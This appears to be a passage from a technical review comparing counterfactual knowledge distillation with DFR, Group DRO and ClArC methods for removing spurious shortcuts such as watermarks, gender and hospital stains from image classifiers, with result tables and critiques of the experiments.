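The four rival corrections need a record of which watermarks are bold. Because that record may not exist, Delzer and Bender also ran them with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps.

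1. It computes a heatmap $h_i$ for each image, either over the pixels or over the outputs of a deeper layer.
2. It measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example with $s_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It can set the similarity to zero for pairs that are not close neighbours.
3. It collects these values in a matrix $S$, forms $I-D^{-1}S$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the row sums of $S$, and computes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
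4. It uses each image's entries in these eigenvectors as coordinates, and the images then form clusters.

The eigenvectors help separate the heatmaps into clusters. Ideally, the heatmaps would form two sets with no similarity between them, and similarity would connect all the heatmaps within each set, directly or through others. Every eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 would then be constant within each set, so all the images in a set would share the same coordinates. Real heatmaps only approximate this, so a person has to look at a plot of the coordinates, draw boundaries around the clusters, and decide in which cluster the classifier relies on the watermark.

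On the symmetric faces, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six (20%) belonged there. It assigned 12 smiling faces to the group with a faint watermark, seven of them correctly. In total, it found 13 of the 20 exceptions among the 1,000 training and validation images and wrongly flagged 29 other images. Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels for the asymmetric version.

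They found this surprising, since SpRAy had originally uncovered the watermark on the horse photographs. But most of those photographs had no watermark, whereas every face has one that varies only in opacity, and a heatmap may not reveal that difference. Delzer and Bender also suggest that the exceptions were too few and too varied to form a recognisable cluster.

### How the methods compare

The table gives Delzer and Bender's results on the test images as percentages. CFKD uses no group labels, so its result is the same in both symmetric comparisons.

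| Method | Symmetric, AGA | Symmetric, WGA | Symmetric with SpRAy labels, AGA | Symmetric with SpRAy labels, WGA | Asymmetric, AGA | Asymmetric, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.3 | 7.3 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| DFR | 57.5 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 4.8 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 42.7 |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 | 27.6 | 64.6 | 34.6 | 65.6 | 14.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 32.6 | 57.0 | 12.6 | 80.5 | 65.4 |
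| CFKD | 79.6 | 51.2 | 79.6 | 51.2 | 86.6 | 84.4 |

CFKD has the highest AGA and WGA on both versions. With true labels, its AGA is 10.9 points higher than RR-ClArC's on the symmetric version and 6.1 points higher on the asymmetric one. The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues gives the same AGA values for the symmetric version, except for DFR, which is 4.5 points lower at 53.0%. These figures come from single runs, but a difference of this size hardly affects CFKD's lead of more than 20 points over DFR.

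The symmetric result is still far from a full correction. A WGA of 51.2% means that in one group the corrected student did about as well as a coin toss. The other three groups had an average accuracy of

$$\frac{4\times 79.6-51.2}{3}\approx 89.1\%.$$

If the student had stopped using the watermark, we would expect the two groups with the same facial expression to have similar accuracies. On the asymmetric version, the accuracies are much more even, with 84.4% in the worst group and an average of 87.3% in the others.

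Group DRO did worst on WGA, the measure it is designed to improve. With true labels on the symmetric version, it lowered WGA from 7.3% to 4.8%, yet with SpRAy's poor labels it raised WGA to 40.8%. Wrong labels are unlikely to be better than correct ones, and Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to how the final model was chosen, which depended on two validation images per minority group.

The same problem explains RR-ClArC's fall from 68.7% to 57.0% with SpRAy labels. Among the 20 versions of the corrected student that scored best on the validation images, Delzer and Bender found one that did about as well on the test images as the best version trained with true labels, so the direction $v$ must have been good enough. The mislabelled validation images led them to select a different version. P-ClArC lost only 1.3 points with the same labels.

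The untargeted augmentation from the 2025 paper had not helped on the follicles and had barely helped on Squares, but here it raised AGA from 51.3% to 63.1%. It outperformed DFR and Group DRO, which used true labels, without needing labels or a teacher. As many as 11.8 of the 28.3 points CFKD gained could therefore have come from extra generated images of any kind. The remaining 16.5 points are better evidence for choosing images that expose the student's mistakes.

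### More images and weaker correlations

Eight exceptions per group are the result of two choices, the number of training images $n$ and the correlation parameter $r$. In the symmetric version, each minority group has

$$n_{\min}=\frac{n(1-r)}{4}$$

images. With $n=800$ and $r=0.96$ this gives 8. Lowering $r$ to 0.6 gives 80, and so does raising $n$ to 8,000. But in the first case each majority group is only four times as large as a minority group, while in the second it is still 49 times as large.

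Bender and colleagues varied both quantities on Squares and on the watermarked faces, comparing CFKD with DFR, RR-ClArC and the uncorrected student. With few images, only CFKD did well. As the number of images grew at a fixed correlation of 0.96, the others improved faster than CFKD but stayed below it. This fits the idea that the other methods' main problem is a shortage of exceptions, and suggests that CFKD's advantage would keep shrinking on larger datasets.

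A stronger correlation sharply reduced the accuracy of DFR, RR-ClArC and the uncorrected student. CFKD's accuracy was very stable on Squares and relatively stable on the faces. At a correlation of 0, where the groups are already balanced, DFR is the same as ordinary training. Here RR-ClArC improved the student about as much as CFKD, but only after an extensive search for good settings.

At a correlation of 1, every smiling face has a bold watermark and every unsmiling face has a faint one. DFR cannot assemble a balanced set, because two of the groups are empty. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC cannot estimate $v$, because no class contains both kinds of watermark. Group DRO could still run on the other two groups, but a classifier that uses only the watermark would label both correctly, so the worst-group loss would not penalize it.

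The asymmetric version would be less of an obstacle for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Even if no smiling face had a bold watermark, the unsmiling faces would still include faces with and without one, and the methods could estimate $v$ from them. The original experiments with both methods had one such empty group. So the methods are unusable only when the correlation is perfect in both classes.

### Three other artificial confounders

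Bender and colleagues had already tested CFKD without any exceptions in 2023, also on CelebA. The task was to recognise blond hair, and they made three versions of the dataset, each with a different artificial confounder:

- a copyright tag of varying opacity
- a brightness shift, which raised or lowered every pixel by up to 24 of 255 levels
- a colour shift, which added up to 24 levels of red and removed up to 12 levels each of green and blue, or did the reverse

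The researchers trained the classifiers on 16,000 images, half of them of blond people. They raised the share of images that followed the usual pairing to as much as 100%, and tested the classifiers on 4,000 images without any correlation. With strong correlations, the accuracy of the uncorrected classifiers fell to as little as 50%. CFKD improved them substantially for all three confounders and brought them closer to the oracle teacher, which reached 91%. Bender and colleagues attribute the oracle's remaining errors to faulty or ambiguous pictures, such as those of people wearing hats.

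To correct the brightness and colour shifts, which heatmaps can't reveal, the teacher only has to judge whether the hair is still blond.

In the same experiments, P-ClArC brought no improvement. Bender and colleagues explain that its developers designed it for an object that is either present or absent and appears in only one class, whereas these confounders varied continuously and could occur in both. But the watermark in Delzer and Bender's dataset also varies continuously and occurs in both classes, and there P-ClArC raised AGA by 14.6 points. The failure in 2023 is therefore stronger evidence against that particular implementation than against P-ClArC in general.

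### Generating a combination that never occurs

CFKD's success at a correlation of 1 is puzzling at first, because its generative model learns from the same biased images as the student. Those images include no unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, which are exactly what CFKD needs.

A generator that had learned the training distribution perfectly would not help here. If smiling and unsmiling faces were equally common, it would assign a probability of ½ to each of the two combinations seen in training and 0 to each of the two unseen ones. When the explainer made the watermark bolder, the generator would tend to add a smile. If the generator treated the mouth and the watermark as independent, it would assign each of the four combinations a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, and the explainer could change one feature without the other.

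Real generators probably lie somewhere in between, and several factors help them vary the mouth and the watermark independently. The two are in different parts of the picture, and a denoising network can fill in each part largely from its surroundings. The training images contain both kinds of mouth and both kinds of watermark, so the generator only has to combine them. SCE also starts from a real photograph, adds only moderate noise, and restores the original pixels outside the relevant region. The normalizing flow from 2023 can also encode images unlike its training images.

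The published examples from 2023 show that this can work. When all the training images followed the usual pairing, the explainer changed the classifier's output for a blond person to "not blond" by blurring the copyright tag while leaving the hair blond. Bender and colleagues don't report how often the explainer produced such combinations, so their frequency can only be judged indirectly, from the accuracy of the corrected classifiers.

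We should expect failure when the generator cannot separate the watermark from the smile. If the watermark lay across the mouth, for instance, the generator's training images would show bold watermarks only on top of smiles, so making the watermark bolder would probably add a smile too. The same could happen if the explainer added so much noise that the generator had to redraw the whole face. In both cases the teacher would correctly judge the counterfactual true, and a version of CFKD that keeps only false counterfactuals would discard it, leaving the student unchanged. An incomplete change would be more harmful, because a teacher might accept a half-smile as unsmiling and add the image with the wrong label.

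### Is the comparison fair?

Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage in 2025 because all the methods that need group labels received perfect ones. They are right about the labels. The results with SpRAy labels better indicate how the rivals would do in practice, and there CFKD's lead over the best of them grows from 10.9 to 15.0 points. But CFKD had an oracle teacher that had learned from balanced data, which none of the rivals received.

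DFR was at a clear disadvantage because Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on images that the network had already trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images it has not trained on, and they report significantly better results that way. Delzer and Bender reasoned that setting some training images aside would have left fewer for the student, which all the methods had to share, and that giving DFR additional images would have been unfair to the others. They acknowledge that reusing training images probably made DFR less effective.

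Reusing images seems to have affected the two versions differently. On the asymmetric version, as on Squares, the student already classified all of DFR's 32 images correctly, and AGA fell slightly. Unseen images would probably have helped here. On the symmetric version, the student was wrong on 13 of the 16 exceptions, so DFR had plenty to correct, yet it reached only 57.5%. This is more likely due to the small number of images than to their reuse. (Delzer and Bender's training accuracies contradict their statement that the follicles were the only dataset on which the student did not already get nearly all of these images right.)

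Delzer and Bender could have tested DFR more fairly without extra data. The 1,000 images of the symmetric version contain ten exceptions in each minority group, counting the validation images. They could have trained a student without these exceptions and then given DFR a balanced set of 40 unseen images. The Waterbirds results suggest that a network can learn the causal feature without seeing exceptions, although that network was pretrained. This design would have left no exceptions for choosing the final model, and 40 images are very few, so it might not have closed a gap of 22 points.

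The rival methods also run much faster than CFKD, whose 4,000 counterfactuals would take about 56 hours, as on Squares. DFR usually finished within a few passes through its 32 images, P-ClArC took one or two minutes, and even the longest run of Group DRO took less than two hours. RR-ClArC needs more computing than P-ClArC because each of its many possible settings requires a separate training run, sometimes of more than 200 passes. A user who already knows about the watermark and has several hundred exceptions could sensibly try DFR or Group DRO first.

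## Blond hair and gender: when the confounder is many features at once

Gender is a much less tidy confounder than a watermark in the corner of a photograph. Delzer and Bender tested the same corrections on CelebA Blond, a dataset made from the same celebrity photographs, in which the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. The confounder is CelebA's yes-or-no label "Male". Blond men are rare in the original collection, and the researchers selected photographs so that the link between hair and gender became even stronger. The 800 training images fall into these groups:

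| Group | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond, men | 392 | 200 |
| Not blond, women | 8 | 200 |
| Blond, women | 392 | 392 |
| Blond, men | 8 | 8 |

(Taken literally, Delzer and Bender's description of the symmetric version would make blond men common. But every worst group accuracy (WGA) they report for this task is a whole number of images out of 165, the size of the smallest test group. That group almost certainly consists of the blond men.)

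### Why gender is harder to correct than a watermark

To infer gender from a face, a classifier has to combine many simpler features, none of which is conclusive. Delzer and Bender mention beards, hairstyles, make-up and the shapes of the chin and eyebrows. This complexity may be why the uncorrected student relied less on gender than on the watermark.

The same complexity makes the shortcut harder to remove. A student can rely on make-up in one photograph and on a beard in the next, so no single change to the images contradicts everything it has learned. The label "Male" doesn't capture all of these features. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that blond hair in CelebA is also correlated with the labels "Heavy Makeup" and "Attractive". A student could use make-up to tell blond women from dark-haired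 women, and accuracies grouped by gender would average over that mistake.

### A counterfactual that changes only the make-up

In the examples Bender and colleagues published in 2025, the counterfactuals for the uncorrected student add or remove make-up but don't change the hair colour. To see what CFKD can achieve with such an image, suppose a simplified student adds 1.5 to its score for blond hair and subtracts 1.5 for dark hair. It also adds 1 for each of four other features (make-up, a narrow jaw, long hair, no beard) and subtracts 1 for each that is missing. It predicts "blond" if the total is positive.

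A dark-haired woman has a narrow jaw, short hair and no make-up. Her score is

$$-1.5-1+1-1+1=-1.5,$$

so the student correctly answers "not blond". The explainer adds make-up, which raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. The teacher sees that her hair is still dark and judges the counterfactual false, and CFKD adds the image to the training data as "not blond". The two photographs now differ in make-up but share a label, which is evidence that make-up doesn't matter.

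If retraining removes make-up from the score and changes nothing else, the altered photograph scores −0.5 and the student classifies it correctly. But a blond man with a beard, a wide jaw and short hair improves only from −2.5 to −1.5, so the student still misclassifies him as "not blond". Retraining might also give hair colour more weight, which would raise his score, but the new image is not direct evidence against using beards or jaws.

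The image also does little to balance the groups. The woman with added make-up is still a dark-haired woman, so CFKD has added an image to that group and none to the minority group of blond men. Removing make-up from a blond woman likewise produces another blond woman. The counterfactual adds to the minority group only if it changes her face enough to turn her into a blond man, which Bender and colleagues say happens "occasionally".

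### Results with gender as the confounder

The table gives Delzer and Bender's test results in per cent. The "Others" columns show the average accuracy on the three groups other than the worst, calculated as $(4\times\mathrm{AGA}-\mathrm{WGA})/3$.

| Method | Symmetric: AGA | WGA | Others | Asymmetric: AGA | WGA | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 72.7 | 38.2 | 84.2 | 76.2 | 40.6 | 88.1 |
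| DFR | 73.1 | 35.8 | 85.5 | 76.9 | 41.8 | 88.6 |
| Group DRO | 73.0 | 39.4 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| P-ClArC | 74.4 | 38.8 | 86.3 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 84.2 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5 | 55.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 66.1 | 82.8 |
| CFKD | 79.1 | 52.1 | 88.1 | 87.2 | 67.9 | 93.6 |

CFKD raised the average group accuracy (AGA) from 72.7% to 79.1% on the symmetric version and from 76.2% to 87.2% on the asymmetric one. No other method gained more than 2.4 points on either version. The untargeted augmentation in the 2025 paper left the symmetric AGA unchanged at 72.7%, although it had helped considerably with the watermark.

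On WGA, CFKD and RR-ClArC are too close to separate. On the symmetric version, RR-ClArC classified 92 of the 165 images in the worst group correctly and CFKD 86. On the asymmetric version, CFKD classified 112 correctly and RR-ClArC 109. With 165 images, the 95% confidence interval around each of these accuracies is about seven percentage points either way. The methods differ more clearly in the other three groups, where RR-ClArC lost accuracy on both versions and CFKD gained. RR-ClArC seems to have made the student more likely to classify men as blond, but also more likely to make other mistakes.

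RR-ClArC and P-ClArC both assume that the confounder corresponds to one direction in the student's representation, which is a strong assumption for a mixture of beards, make-up and jaws. Bender and colleagues tested something similar in 2026 with a linear classifier on top of a large pretrained network. Removing the gender direction and retraining the classifier eliminated 22.6% of its errors, while CFKD eliminated 70.6%. They explain that such a network spreads a concept over several redundant directions, so removing one leaves the others available. P-ClArC also suffered from the small validation set. For the asymmetric version, results on the set's two blond men favoured a projection after the first layer, but one after the sixth would have worked better on the test images.

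CFKD's lead on the symmetric version is less certain than the table suggests. The 2025 paper reports an AGA of 77.5% for DFR instead of 73.1%, which would reduce the lead to 1.6 points. Sampling error alone could account for a difference of that size with 165 images.

On the symmetric version, the corrected student still misclassified almost half of the worst group. The correction eliminated 23.4% of the student's errors, measured by AGA, compared with 46.2% on the asymmetric version and 58.0% for the watermark. One possible reason for the larger share on the asymmetric version is that its training set contains 200 dark-haired women, so the student had already been trained on some feminine faces without blond hair.

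### How the explainer limits the correction

Bender and colleagues (2026) concede that SCE can change features one at a time only if the features lie in separate parts of the picture. Make-up overlaps with the shape of the face, and a beard overlaps with the chin. Bender and colleagues also found that SCE often changed the student's answer by painting masks and textures onto faces, which then no longer looked like real photographs. Such images teach the student little about how actual men and women differ.

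They compared SCE with DiDAE, the much faster diffusion autoencoder from Bender and Morik. DiDAE edits one component of its description of a face at a time, so it can change hair colour or gender even though both affect much of the picture. DiDAE scored 71.8 for diversity, while SCE scored 22.8. CFKD removed 35.5% of the student's errors with DiDAE, averaged over four runs, and 23.4% with SCE in a single run. The 23.4% equals the gain calculated above from the 2025 results, so it probably comes from the same run.

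This supports the view that changing overlapping features separately improves the correction. A plain diffusion autoencoder, which changed hair, gender and make-up together, eliminated only 5.0% on average, with wide variation between runs. A teacher would classify many of its counterfactuals as true because the hair had changed, and CFKD would discard them. But the researchers fitted DiDAE's components to CelebA's own attribute labels, so its result doesn't show what CFKD could do for a confounder that nobody has annotated.

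DiDAE also lets a teacher judge a whole component at once instead of each image, which takes less work. On Squares this worked as well as the oracle, but on the blond task it reduced the gain in one run from 32.7% to 20.9%. The components were less cleanly separated on that task, so some images were wrongly accepted or rejected along with the rest of their component.

### Noisy labels and an unplanned confounder

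Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Such errors do the most damage in rare groups. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 dark-haired men and 20 blond ones, and annotators mistakenly label 1% of the dark-haired men blond. A third of the 30 men labelled blond then have dark hair. If the eight training exceptions included errors like these, DFR and Group DRO would give extra weight to wrong labels. The same errors in the test set would lower the measured accuracy of a student that judged the hair correctly.

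Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the gender groups by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy, but obtained no usable labels for either version. The clusters often followed background colour instead, and they suspect that it happened to correlate with blond hair in their selection of 1,000 images. They had no background labels and did not pursue it. The student may therefore have had a second confounder that neither AGA nor WGA measured, because both compare only groups defined by hair and gender.

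### Does CFKD scale to several confounders?

Bender and colleagues claimed in 2025 that scaling to several confounders is "no problem" for CFKD. Part of their argument is about the weakness of the alternatives. With two classes and $c$ confounders of two values each, there are $2^{c+1}$ groups. If each of two confounders breaks the usual pairing in 2% of images, independently of the other, then among 1,000 images we should expect

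$$1{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.02=0.4$$

that break both. A method that reweights existing images has almost nothing to work with. CFKD, on the other hand, can generate the missing images, and an explainer that makes diverse counterfactuals should reveal each feature the student uses.

This argument is sound but incomplete, since changing one feature at a time may not be enough. Suppose make-up, jaw shape and hairstyle each match hair colour in every training photograph, and CFKD generates images that change only one of the three. A majority vote of the three features is still right on every image in the enlarged dataset, because at least two of them always match. The student could learn that vote and continue to ignore hair colour.

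Another round of CFKD could reveal the vote, since the explainer would now have to change two features together to alter the student's answer, but this conflicts with the aim of changing only one. The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues describes the same tension for a student that relies about equally on two features. If the explainer changes one, the other still favours the original class, and whether the answer changes depends on chance. Running several rounds therefore seems more important when there are several confounders, but Delzer and Bender ran only one.

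The experiments on the five datasets each score the student on a single designated confounder, so they don't settle what happens when several confounders interact, which Delzer and Bender themselves call an open question. The improvement at zero correlation is only indirect evidence, since it may come from the oracle's general knowledge of the task. The blond task is a closer test because gender is made up of many features, but its scores don't show which of them the student stopped using. A direct test could add a watermark that also correlates with blond hair and report the accuracy for all eight combinations of hair color (blond or not), gender and watermark.

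### Confounders that arise from class imbalance

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, applied CFKD where several confounders could arise without anyone planting them. They studied datasets in which one class has far fewer images than the other. If the rare class has only $n$ images, an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all images will be the same in all $n$ of them with probability

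$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n=2^{1-n}.$$

With one image this is certain, and each further image halves the probability. A classifier could then mistake the feature for a sign of the rare class. Images of the common class that also have the feature can correct this mistake, but Hackstein and Bender note that severe class imbalance causes other problems in training.

The experiments used 100 or 200 images of the rare class and 10 to 30 times as many of the common one. At $n=100$ a perfect coincidence is practically impossible, but among 512 independent features of this kind, about 29 would be split at least 60 to 40 in the rare class by chance. The photographs also contain real correlations, such as the one between gender and make-up.

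The tasks were to recognise smiling or male faces in CelebA and tumours in a version of Camelyon17 with the differences between hospitals removed. The starting classifier was a pretrained ResNet-18, then trained on batches with equal numbers of images from both classes. SCE generated counterfactuals for 1,000 images, an oracle labelled the counterfactuals, and the classifier trained further on the original and generated images. The comparison method, focal loss, gives more weight to images that are difficult for the classifier. Scores are F1 in per cent, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of cases found).

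| Task | Rare-class images | Imbalance | Balanced batches | Focal loss | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 | 10:1 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 89.6 |
| Smiling | 100 | 30:1 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| Smiling | 200 | 10:1 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 88.0 |
| Smiling | 200 | 30:1 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Male | 100 | 10:1 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Male | 100 | 30:1 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Male | 200 | 10:1 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 |
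| Male | 200 | 30:1 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Tumour | 100 | 10:1 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Tumour | 100 | 30:1 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Tumour | 200 | 10:1 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Tumour | 200 | 30:1 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

In these rows, CFKD improved on balanced batches by an average of 6.8 points with 100 rare-class images, but by only 1.7 points with 200. This fits the theory that scarcity creates the problem. It also means collecting another 100 real images would remove much of the need for CFKD.

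The F1 scores don't establish Hackstein and Bender's conclusion that CFKD identified and removed the spurious correlations, because in the main experiments they neither named the confounders nor measured accuracy in groups defined by them. More balanced classes could be a simpler explanation for the scores. This version of CFKD keeps true counterfactuals, so each unsmiling face that the explainer successfully turns into a smiling one adds an image to the rare class. With 100 smiling faces and 1,000 others, several hundred such images could largely balance the classes, whether or not the classifier had relied on a confounder. Training on the false counterfactuals alone would help to separate the effect of balancing the classes from that of removing confounders.

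### The cost of many classes

All these tasks have two classes. With $C$ classes, four counterfactuals per target class for each of 1,000 images make

$$4\times 1{,}000\times(C-1),$$

which is 4,000 for two classes and 36,000 for ten. At SCE's speed of 0.02 per second, the larger number would take about 500 hours on one processor, and an expert who spent five seconds on each image would need 50 hours to judge them.

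CFKD could instead use one target class per image, which its algorithm allows. The total would stay at 4,000 counterfactuals, but ten classes form 90 combinations of original and target class, so each combination would have about 44, compared with 2,000 in each direction for two classes. A confounder that affects only one pair of classes would be easy to miss.

Labeling is also harder with more than two classes. With two classes, if the teacher rejects "blond", the counterfactual must be "not blond", so CFKD can safely restore the original label. If the classes were black, brown and blond, an attempt to turn black hair blond might produce brown hair. The teacher would reject "blond", and restoring "black" would add a wrong label. The teacher would have to name the correct class, as the oracle does in Hackstein and Bender's version, instead of only accepting or rejecting the change.

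## Tumour patches from two hospitals, and classifiers built on foundation models

A hospital's stain is a simpler confounder than gender, but it colours the whole image, including the cells that determine the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender tested CFKD and the four competing methods on this confounder using Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, some of which contain breast-cancer metastases (tumours that have spread from the breast). Each image is a small patch of a slide, scaled to 128 by 128 pixels, and the classifier predicts whether it contains cancer. The patches come from two hospitals, one with pinkish images and the other with more purple ones.

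### How a stain can come to predict cancer

Delzer and Bender describe how this could happen. One hospital might mainly do preventive examinations, so most of its samples would be healthy. Another might specialise in treating breast cancer and see mostly patients who have already been diagnosed. If the hospitals prepare or scan their slides differently, colour predicts cancer in the combined dataset, and a classifier can learn to tell the hospitals' equipment apart instead of recognising tumours. Such a classifier would probably fail at a third hospital.

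The 800 training patches fall into these groups:

| Group | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital with few tumours | 392 | 200 |
| Healthy, hospital with many tumours | 8 | 200 |
| Tumour, hospital with few tumours | 8 | 8 |
| Tumour, hospital with many tumours | 392 | 392 |

In the asymmetric version, 4% of one hospital's patches and 66% of the other's contain tumours, which is believable for a screening clinic and a cancer centre. The symmetric version, with 2% and 98%, is less realistic because the cancer centre would supply almost no healthy tissue.

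On the symmetric version, the uncorrected student correctly classified 198 of the 200 validation patches (99.0%) but 55.3% of the test patches. On the asymmetric version, it correctly classified 88.5% of the validation patches and 75.4% of the test patches. With 1,700 test patches in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a group's accuracy is at most ±2.4 percentage points.

### A mixed result

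The table gives Delzer and Bender's test results in per cent. The "Others" columns again show the average accuracy on the three groups other than the worst.

| Method | Symmetric: AGA | WGA | Others | Asymmetric: AGA | WGA | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.3 | 9.2 | 70.7 | 75.4 | 42.1 | 86.5 |
| DFR | 63.2 | 23.0 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 60.5 | 88.9 |
| Group DRO | 72.6 | 53.9 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 82.8 |
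| P-ClArC | 72.1 | 62.6 | 75.3 | 81.5 | 65.3 | 86.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 | 68.7 | 85.5 | 75.1 | 54.9 | 81.8 |
| CFKD | 78.7 | 45.9 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 36.2 | 88.5 |

On the symmetric version, CFKD raised the average group accuracy (AGA) by 23.4 points but finished 2.6 points behind RR-ClArC. In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues report the same two values and say that RR-ClArC won narrowly. The margin was narrow on AGA, the only measure they give, but CFKD was 22.8 points behind on worst group accuracy (WGA). The student corrected with CFKD did better than the one corrected with RR-ClArC on three groups but misclassified more than half of the fourth.

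RR-ClArC is well suited to stains because a stain shifts the colour of every patch in much the same way. A single direction in the student's representation can therefore capture it, and eight exceptions may be enough to estimate that direction. RR-ClArC requires a record of which hospital each patch came from, but hospitals normally keep one, and Camelyon17 includes it. CFKD's ability to work without group labels is therefore little advantage here, unless the developers do not suspect that the classifier relies on the hospital.

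RR-ClArC's 2.6-point lead is uncertain because results can vary by more than that between implementations or runs. In the 2025 paper, DFR reaches an AGA of 71.9% on the same task, 8.7 points more than Delzer and Bender report. Untargeted augmentation with a diffusion model left AGA at 55.3%, so additional images alone do not explain CFKD's gain.

CFKD failed on the asymmetric version, where AGA stayed at 75.4% and WGA fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The classifier made about 100 more errors among the 1,700 patches of the worst group and about 100 fewer in the rest. DFR reached the highest AGA, and Group DRO had by far the most even accuracies across groups. RR-ClArC raised WGA but lost accuracy in other groups.

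### Why CFKD may have failed on the asymmetric version

The uneven groups alone do not explain the problem, because CFKD raised AGA by 11 to 27 points on the asymmetric versions of all three other datasets. Retraining only the last layer cannot be the cause either, because DFR refitted the same layer of the same student with just 32 patches and gained 6.4 points. The earlier layers must therefore have contained useful information about tumours.

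Another possibility is that the student was too poor at recognising tumours. It misclassified 23 validation patches. Given the reported accuracies, these must be 18 healthy patches, four tumour patches from the hospital with many tumours, and one of the two tumour patches from the other hospital. If the student classifies a healthy patch with low confidence, a slight alteration is enough to change its prediction to "tumour". The teacher would label this counterfactual as false, and CFKD would add it to the training data as another healthy patch. Many such additions would bias the student towards predicting "healthy" and lower its accuracy on the tumours it already tended to miss. The fall in WGA fits this account. But the student trained on the asymmetric watermark dataset made 45 validation errors, and CFKD corrected it well, so a weak student cannot be the whole explanation either.

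In Camelyon17, unlike the other datasets, the confounder and the causal feature occupy the same pixels. To enlarge the group of eight, the explainer must recolour a tumour patch from the hospital with many tumours without removing the cancer cells. On the symmetric version, recolouring is enough because colour almost determines the student's answer. On the asymmetric version, colour cannot separate healthy from cancerous patches within the hospital with many tumours, so the student must also use the tissue, and an explainer that follows the student's gradient will tend to change both colour and tissue. If the tumour disappears along with the stain, the teacher correctly judges the counterfactual true and CFKD discards it, so the group of eight stays small.

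Measurements from October 2026 support this account. Bender and colleagues used a separate network to record how much each counterfactual changed the probability of a tumour and how much it changed the stain. With $\Delta$ for this pair of changes, they computed

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\sqrt{2}-\lVert\Delta\rVert_1/\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{2}-1},$$

which is 1 if only one of them changed and 0 if both changed equally. CFKD's explainer, SCE, averaged 16.3%. An edit with that score changes one feature about half as much as the other. SCE's second counterfactual of a patch also changed the two in the same proportion as its first. However, all the tumour patches in this experiment came from one hospital, so the generative model had never seen an exception, and this probably made the features harder to separate.

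Such mixed counterfactuals would also make feedback accuracy an unreliable criterion for choosing the final student in CFKD. A student that still relies on the stain would score well, because the teacher would accept its counterfactuals as true. Counting the false counterfactuals in each group would show whether this happened. If few of the false counterfactuals were recoloured tumour patches, the explainer caused the problem.

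### Why pre-training does not remove the problem

The students so far were each trained on only 800 images. A network trained on a much broader range of images might not mistake a stain for a disease. A foundation model is a large network that its developers train on a large and varied collection of images so that others can adapt it to many tasks. It converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image's content. A developer with few labelled images can train a linear classifier on the embeddings without changing the model, or fine-tune the model's own layers as well.

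Scale alone does not prevent Clever Hans strategies. In 2025, Bender and colleagues pointed to studies that found that pathology foundation models systematically encode the scanner and the laboratory's way of preparing tissue, and that this seriously reduces diagnostic accuracy. This encoding is unsurprising, because pre-training encourages a model to represent how images differ, including in ways a later user will want to ignore, and the stain is one of the most visible differences between slides.

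The user's own data then determine how the classifier uses the embedding. As an illustration, suppose an embedding consists of only two numbers. The tissue value $t$ averages 1 for tumours and −1 for healthy tissue, with a variance of 1 around each average. The stain value $h$ averages 1 for the hospital with many tumours and −1 for the other, with a variance of only 0.25, because colour is easier to measure. If hospital and diagnosis always match in the training data and the two variations are independent and normally distributed, the best linear rule weights each number by its average divided by its variance:

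$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1}\,t+\frac{1}{0.25}\,h=t+4h.$$

A positive score means "tumour". A typical healthy patch from the hospital with many tumours has $t=-1$ and $h=1$, so it scores 3 and the classifier wrongly labels it "tumour". The embedding contains the information needed to classify the patch correctly, but training on the biased data gives that information a low weight.

### Correcting classifiers built on UNI

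Bender and colleagues applied CFKD and DFR to classifiers based on UNI, a foundation model for pathology, using 1,000 patches from Camelyon17 and a correlation parameter of 0.96. The figures are AGA in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-18 trained from scratch | UNI, fine-tuned | UNI, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.3 | 67.9 | 70.6 |
| DFR | 71.9 | 68.3 | 73.6 |
| CFKD | 78.7 | 70.6 | 75.2 |

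Before correction, UNI scored 12.6 to 15.3 points higher in AGA than the small network. But it still misclassified three patches in ten when the groups were balanced, which is far from reliable. Fine-tuning did slightly worse than the linear classifier, possibly because it also let the model's own layers adapt to the shortcut.

CFKD performed best in all three cases, but it eliminated only 8.4% of the fine-tuned model's errors and 15.6% of the linear classifier's, compared with 52.3% of the small network's. The small network was therefore the most accurate of the three after correction. CFKD's leads over DFR on UNI are 2.3 and 1.6 points, which are small given that DFR's result for the small network differs by 8.7 points between papers. Bender and colleagues did not test RR-ClArC on UNI, although it had beaten CFKD on this dataset.

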